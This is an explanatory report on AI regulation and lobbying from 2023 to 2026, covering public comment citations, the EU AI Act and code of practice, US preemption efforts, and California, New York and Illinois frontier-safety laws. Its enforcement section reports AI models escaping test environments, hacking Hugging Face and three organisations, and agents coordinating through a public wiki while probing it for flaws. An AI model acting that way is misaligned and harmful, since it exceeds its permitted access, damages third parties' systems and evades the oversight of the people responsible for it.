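Public comments are a good place to look, because agencies publish most of them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) studied 40 federal dockets, the files for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets were chosen because they were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They contained 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical campaign letters and unreadable files, leaving 2,664 comments.

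The researchers then used a language model to extract the citations from each comment, and checked its output against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and at least 80% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters by organisation.

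Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared commenters at equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The other groups' rates, with business set at 1, were:

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 (not significant) |
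| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited much more research than businesses, which cited mostly websites. Tran and colleagues say in their summary that these three groups also cited significantly more legal sources, but in the detailed figures this is clear only for civil society.

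This is evidence against the idea that comments alone produce information capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who developed the concept, argued that well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of complex technical information. If AI companies were doing this through comments, one would expect their comments to contain more technical sources than anyone else's, but they contained fewer. Tran and colleagues note that this is also hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

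However, the comparison holds comment length constant, which leaves out part of the volume that concerned Wagner. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 of the 2,664 comments, and a long comment takes time to read even if it cites nothing. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources, so the industry as a whole supplied more evidence than the figures for businesses alone show.

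A citation count also leaves out unpublished information, such as what a developer tells an agency about its newest model's capabilities, even though the agency may have no other source for it. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations, so a study that a comment misrepresents counts as much as one that it reports fairly.

Of 779 commenters, 56% also cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that any risk of information capture through comments comes from particular organisations, not from industry as a whole. Their figures don't support their other claim, that businesses most often refer to their own research. Among cited research articles, 16% of those in business comments were the commenter's own, compared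 with 40% for universities. Businesses did stand out for relying on unreviewed work, with preprints making up 64% of the in-house research they cited.

The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only dockets, which do not record private meetings, draft wording, congressional testimony or job offers. The researchers also could not measure influence, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. Earlier research they review on other federal rules found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that has already explained its position to officials in person may not need to cite many sources in its written comments.

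Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research and greater transparency about lobbying. One of their interviewees expected disclosing meetings to help only slightly. Another thought the most important stage may be the earliest, before there is a draft for the public to comment on, because that is when the framing of a law is settled.

### The argument that it is too early to legislate

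Yew and Judge argue that companies use claims about AI safety to steer governments away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards. In their account, companies describe their tests for dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough for a safety framework to rely on, but also describe the science of testing as very young, which makes detailed legislation look premature. Companies and governments then fund more research on testing, which makes the frameworks look more scientific while oversight stays voluntary.

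OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risks and capabilities were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. In Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, Dario Amodei gave the immaturity of these methods as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also point to the UK's AI Security Institute, which often does not publish its test results or tell the public whether companies acted on them. They warn that such an institute may reassure people about a private safety system without making it safer.

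Yew and Judge's evidence comes from what companies have written. It shows that companies make this argument when legislation is under discussion, but not that it changed legislators' minds. They do not say that the tests are useless, and the science of testing really is immature. Amodei's letter also said the amended bill could reduce serious risks, so he was not opposing all legislation.

Still, immature tests are a problem for voluntary standards too. If they are too unreliable for a statute, a company should not rely on them to decide that its own model is safe to release. Legislators can partly avoid the problem by requiring reasonable care without specifying a test, as SB 1047 did in the end. They can also ask anyone who says it is too early to legislate what test results would justify a law. Without an answer, a company could make the same argument against every future bill.

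## Europe, 2023 to 2026: a binding law and a code companies may choose to sign

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI. It would have put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it contained little about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators spent much of the next two and a half years arguing about these models, and AI companies lobbied them throughout.

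### What OpenAI requested

One option was to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents from the Commission to show how OpenAI opposed this. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern about the high-risk label. A Commission source said that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

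In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task rather than on those that build it. OpenAI wanted legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass as human work, because it thought the Act's labelling rules were enough. It also asked for exemptions for tasks such as drafting exam questions, and for permission to make urgent safety updates without a long official assessment.

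OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Developers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) instead faced a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI supported this new category. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that only help a person make a decision. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request.

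The documents show what OpenAI requested, but not why legislators agreed. Larger companies had made similar requests. The point about uses also has some merit, since software that drafts exam questions for a teacher is less worrying than software that grades the exam. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made a better criticism when he noted that OpenAI boasted about its safeguards but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. Eight months after OpenAI sent the white paper, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for licensing.

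### "Mandatory self-regulation"

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators were moving towards a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Euractiv (2023) obtained a paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Companies could choose whether to sign, and the commitments would bind those that did, but initially without sanctions (The Decoder, *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). Developers would publish data sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Legislation would focus on general-purpose systems and their uses rather than the underlying models.

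The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The main ones were Mistral, a startup founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. Both built foundation models, so rules on models would have applied directly to them, while rules on uses would have applied mostly to their customers. Mistral also had good political connections through an adviser, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. The governments were receptive because they wanted Europe to have companies that could compete with American ones. But exempting foundation models to protect Mistral would also have exempted those of OpenAI and Google.

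The proposal resembled the pledge without sanctions in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race. AI experts wrote to the German government in protest. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

### How the law and the code fit together

The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in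 Biden's executive order and SB 1047.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice supplies the detail. The three governments therefore got their code, but it is backed by a statute and fines. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides the code into three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the few providers with systemic-risk models need the safety and security chapter.

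Signing affects how a company shows that it meets its duties and how closely the Commission supervises it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Follow the code | Use other adequate means and explain them to the Commission's AI Office, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's |
| Supervision | The AI Office mainly checks whether the company follows the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
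| First months | The AI Office presumes good faith if some measures are not yet in place | No such assurance |

Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company may withdraw its signature at any time, but it would have to stop offering its models in Europe to escape the legal duties.

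Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also commit to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, which builds on the promise to stop that companies made at Seoul. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it now has to justify them to the AI Office, which can object.

### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which was split among four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Three drafts came out between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

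Model providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access and helped them weaken the code. The Commission had already defended the workshops, saying that the code was addressed mainly to providers, and had promised to share the minutes with every participant.

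This is a reasonable defence of holding the workshops, since drafters need to know what a developer can do, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about influence, because other participants can read an argument in the minutes only after the chairs have heard it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying when the code came out that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", which did not help to answer that complaint.

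The same two campaign groups calculated in 2025 that digital companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on every digital law, so it doesn't show how much they spent on the AI Act or the code.

### Who signed

About 26 companies signed the code at the start, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Google signed despite its stated worry about the effect of Europe's AI rules on innovation. In 2023 Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI was later among the first to announce that it would sign the code.

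xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. This is a surprising choice for a company that was late with its own safety framework, but the safety chapter may have been the easier one to accept. It leaves much of the judgment about risk to the company, while a copyright policy affects which data it can train on.

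Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reports that its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would hold back both frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. Lawyers could check the second objection by comparing each measure with the Act, but Kaplan's statement did not identify any measure. The first objection is odd, because a company that signs gets an approved way to comply, while one that refuses has to persuade the AI Office that its own way is good enough. Meta may have thought it could negotiate better terms alone.

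Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the code by early 2026. The US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

### The call for delay and the omnibus

In the summer of 2025 a group of European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Commission declined, as The Decoder reported in *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Four months later it proposed its own delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a single bill that amends several laws. It said the technical standards and testing bodies companies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready.

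The Act's main dates are now these, with the postponements taken from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
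| Rules for high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Companies that wanted a delay got most of it for hiring software, credit scoring and similar uses, but got none for frontier models. People who worry mainly about the harm AI already does have reason to be unhappy, since the rules the EU postponed cover biased hiring software.

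### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties on general-purpose models were binding but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. The AI Office instead held what it called technical compliance dialogues with providers. Its powers began on August 2, 2026, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps:

1. It can demand documents and other information.
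2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary.
3. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company can also offer commitments of its own at this stage, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could owe more than €9 billion. The penalties in SB 1047, which depended on a model's computing cost, would have been far smaller.

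Staffing may limit oversight more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Commission department generally can't match the salaries of the industry it oversees, as the American nuclear operators' institute could.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that it went to about ten companies, including some in China. The other set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Virkkunen put their number at about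 20, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts it at more than 30.

By then the AI Office had a harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two models had produced more than 700 agents that worked together on the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the internet, and Claude got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

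In a third case, between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to leave results and hints for one another. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also probed the site for security flaws. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

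OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions the office sent on November 6: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. It received the replies on November 24.

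On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. As of December 6, it had not opened them and had fined no one under the rules for general-purpose models.

The companies would have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that providers of systemic-risk models must also assess risks from development, which would include the risk that a model escapes its test environment. If the companies win that argument, the Act may not cover the stage at which a frontier model is least understood. The companies may also have a second defence, since the incidents took place before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to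 fine. Politics could also matter, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Law and promises compared

The law already has one clear advantage over voluntary promises. Companies that never published the framework they had promised at Seoul faced no penalty, whereas Meta still has the same legal duties after refusing to sign the code.

But a legal duty alone did not guarantee compliance. The companies in the second set of requests had ignored the duty to publish a training-data summary for up to a year, while the Commission had no power to enforce it. For these companies, the unenforced rule seems to have been about as effective as a voluntary promise, even though writing a summary takes little work compared with securing model weights. Publishing one can, however, expose a company to copyright claims.

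Incident reporting gives a more favourable picture of the law, but it is hard to interpret. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*. The AI Office could not punish anyone until two days later, and the companies may well have been thinking of that date. But both had already shared nonpublic information with the US government under the White House commitments, so they might have told the Commission anyway. Virkkunen said in November that companies did report incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, a problem that a reporting duty can't fix.

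The best evidence for the law is that the AI Office could insist on formal replies after the companies voluntarily handed over insufficient documents. The facts and the companies were the same, and only this power was new. Under a voluntary commitment, the matter would probably have ended with those documents. The Commission has not announced whether the formal replies were any better.

None of this shows that the Act has made frontier models safer. Both companies had signed the code, and their models still broke into other people's systems nearly a year after the duties began. There might have been more such incidents without the Act, but every leading developer sells in Europe, so there are no similar companies outside the law to compare them with. Outsiders also get less information than they did under the White House commitments, because signatories send their frameworks and risk reports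 to the AI Office and often need to publish only a summary or nothing at all. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The effect of enforcement is easier to test with the training-data summaries, because companies have to make them public. The companies that received the August requests had ignored this duty for a year while nobody enforced it. If most of them publish a summary within the next year, that would be fairly good evidence that enforcement was the reason.

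## The United States in 2025: an attempt to block state laws and the first safety statutes

After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, no federal rule dealt specifically with frontier developers. By the end of March, more than 781 AI bills were pending in the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Over the rest of the year, AI companies and their allies in Washington twice tried and failed to get Congress to block state AI laws. Meanwhile, California and New York passed the first American safety laws for frontier models.

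### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments, and the law firm Mintz (2025) lists federal preemption of state laws among their subjects. Lehane (2025) submitted OpenAI's proposals on March 13. OpenAI suggested that the government give AI companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily gave it access to their models (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025).

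OpenAI's offer was not generous. The government already had some of what it included, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to work with the federal AI Safety Institute on testing. The government would have given up binding state laws in return for access that a company could later withdraw.

Google also wanted the federal government to override state rules on frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted it to regulate how companies develop models, leaving states to police harmful uses. Meta's submission focused on protecting open models. Anthropic wanted the government to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and help build more power stations, but didn't ask for preemption.

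The plan Trump published in July directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, but also stated that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the plan for addressing conflicting state laws. Congress had by then rejected a much stronger measure.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to Duffy's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, it would have covered existing laws as well as new ones, including rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause and would otherwise have voted against it.

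Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but restricts a bill to matters of federal money, so they turned the ban into a funding condition. The version that the Commerce Committee released on June 5 applied the condition to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States would have had to choose between that money and their AI laws.

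The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Dario Amodei wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt, given how fast AI was changing. Some Republican senators feared deepfakes and job losses, and objected to the federal government overriding the states, The Markup (2025) reported.

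Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of those Republicans, agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, including some that protect children online. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the compromise did nothing for children or consumers and gave technology companies a new shield against lawsuits, according to IAPP. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it in the early hours of July 1.

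That number exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision, because a vote to keep it would have achieved nothing once the deal had collapsed. Many of the 99 senators who voted to delete it still wanted some limit on state laws.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress on November 25 to oppose the idea (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The leaders left preemption out of the bill.

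On December 11, Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), after Congress had just declined twice to override state AI laws. The order called for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025). It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws. The order left the state laws in force, and Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers who analysed it, expected it to face legal hurdles.

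Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft had to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety, data centres, and how state governments buy and use AI, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. These exceptions apply to the proposed law and do not appear to stop the task force from suing over a child safety rule. The Federal Communications Commission opened its own inquiry into preemption. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

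Companies could also sue, and on December 29 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The suit is consistent with xAI's refusal to sign the European code's chapters on transparency and copyright. The Institute for Law & AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published short, general descriptions of their data. If the attorney general accepts those as sufficient, the law may not require anyone to reveal a secret, which would weaken xAI's case. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

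The Justice Department had more success in Colorado. In April 2026 it joined another xAI suit, challenging a 2024 state law on AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. The legislature replaced that law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled on whether the original was valid. Colorado politicians had been trying to revise the law since they passed it, so the suit may only have hastened the change.

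### One national rule or many state ones

The best argument for preemption is that a frontier model is a national product. Developers train a model once and offer it everywhere, so they can't build a separate version for each state. If one large state sets a strict rule, that rule may in effect apply to the whole country, including people who can't vote in that state. Conflicting rules also cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. OpenAI and its allies also argued that delay would help China.

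The main argument against blocking state laws is that Congress had passed no general safety rules for AI. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, said it was "absurd" to do nothing federally and also tell states to do nothing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell gives fighting robocalls and deepfakes as examples of what states can do in the meantime. States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

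Both sides said they wanted a national standard, but they disagreed about whether to block state laws before one existed, as the moratorium would have done. A company that mainly wanted uniformity could instead have asked Congress to pass a federal safety law that overrode state laws.

How bad the patchwork is also depends on the kind of law. Most of the hundreds of state bills had nothing to do with frontier safety, and the frontier safety laws are very similar. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each passed one, and all three laws applied to roughly the same few companies. A developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each duty. The complaint about a patchwork is more convincing for laws like Colorado's, which can affect any business that uses software to choose job applicants or borrowers.

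The industry's behaviour also changed. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying for state AI laws, though they wanted opposite kinds, according to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a lawyer's analysis based on POLITICO's reporting.

### California's SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and the state would protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and encourage outside checks. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July he added much of what the experts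 had recommended.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have the most duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Regulatory Oversight (2025) describe the main ones:

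1. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.
2. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. A large developer must include the results of its safety assessments.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.
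4. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. Developers may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblowers can sue, but they can win only court orders and legal fees.

Only the attorney general can enforce the other duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The EU's AI Act allows a fine about 15 times as large for a company of that size.

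SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and it does not require audits. Wiener included audits in the July version but dropped them before the final vote, and he has predicted that they might return under the next governor.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. It would have preferred a federal law, but said that AI development would continue whether or not Washington reached a consensus, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It also warned him about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The objection was poor because the bill's main duties began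 at $500 million in revenue. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. Meta called the signed law a positive step.

OpenAI's first request was more reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to write the same report twice. But a federal testing agreement is voluntary and need not require a published framework, so the request would have let a developer meet its legal duty in California through an agreement it was free to drop.

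### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted a law closer to SB 1047. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. Jack Clark of Anthropic said penalties of that size for technical mistakes could threaten smaller companies. Bores answered that the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training.

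In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to bring RAISE much closer to California's law. The version she agreed to in December 2025 dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowered the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

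Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill restores a requirement that California dropped. From 2028, large developers must pay outside auditors to check every year whether they follow their own frameworks. The public will see redacted summaries, while state officials get the full reports, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

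| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

TechNet, a trade group, objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard to apply. This is a fair worry, especially since the developers choose and pay the auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it said it would run, but judging whether those tests were any good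 is much harder.

State legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The companies' support for SB 315 weakens the claim that they oppose every actual rule. But by 2026 they had already written frameworks, which California required them to publish, so the audits were the only costly addition.

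### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While the California legislature was debating SB 53 in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had sponsored SB 1047 and was sponsoring SB 53. NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas.

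OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring into a more conventional company. Calvin wrote in October that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, got a similar demand and said that, if asked, he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't paying him.

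Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

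Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money. An advocacy group that intervenes in a lawsuit should expect questions about its funding, just as a company should disclose what it stands to gain from a policy. But his explanation does not account for the demand for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Encode refused to hand over the documents and said that OpenAI never followed up, which suggests that OpenAI had little need for them. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a nonprofit with a few employees has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, and that expense may make others hesitate to criticise the company.

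### A framework as a promise and as a statute

Publishing a safety framework and following it is now both a promise AI companies made in Seoul and a requirement of California law, so the two can be compared directly.

| | Seoul promise | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Journalists, researchers and campaign groups | The attorney general, who can demand documents, and whistleblowers |
| Cost of a breach | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation |
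| How a company can change its framework | By publishing its reasons | By publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Whether a company can stop having one | Yes | Not while it is covered by the law |

As the third row shows, the statute adds little to the content of a framework. *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq guide for company lawyers, notes the 30-day deadline, but no official has to approve a change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, apparently without needing anyone's permission. The law is more useful against a company that publishes a strict framework and doesn't follow it.

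### Alleged breaches and enforcement

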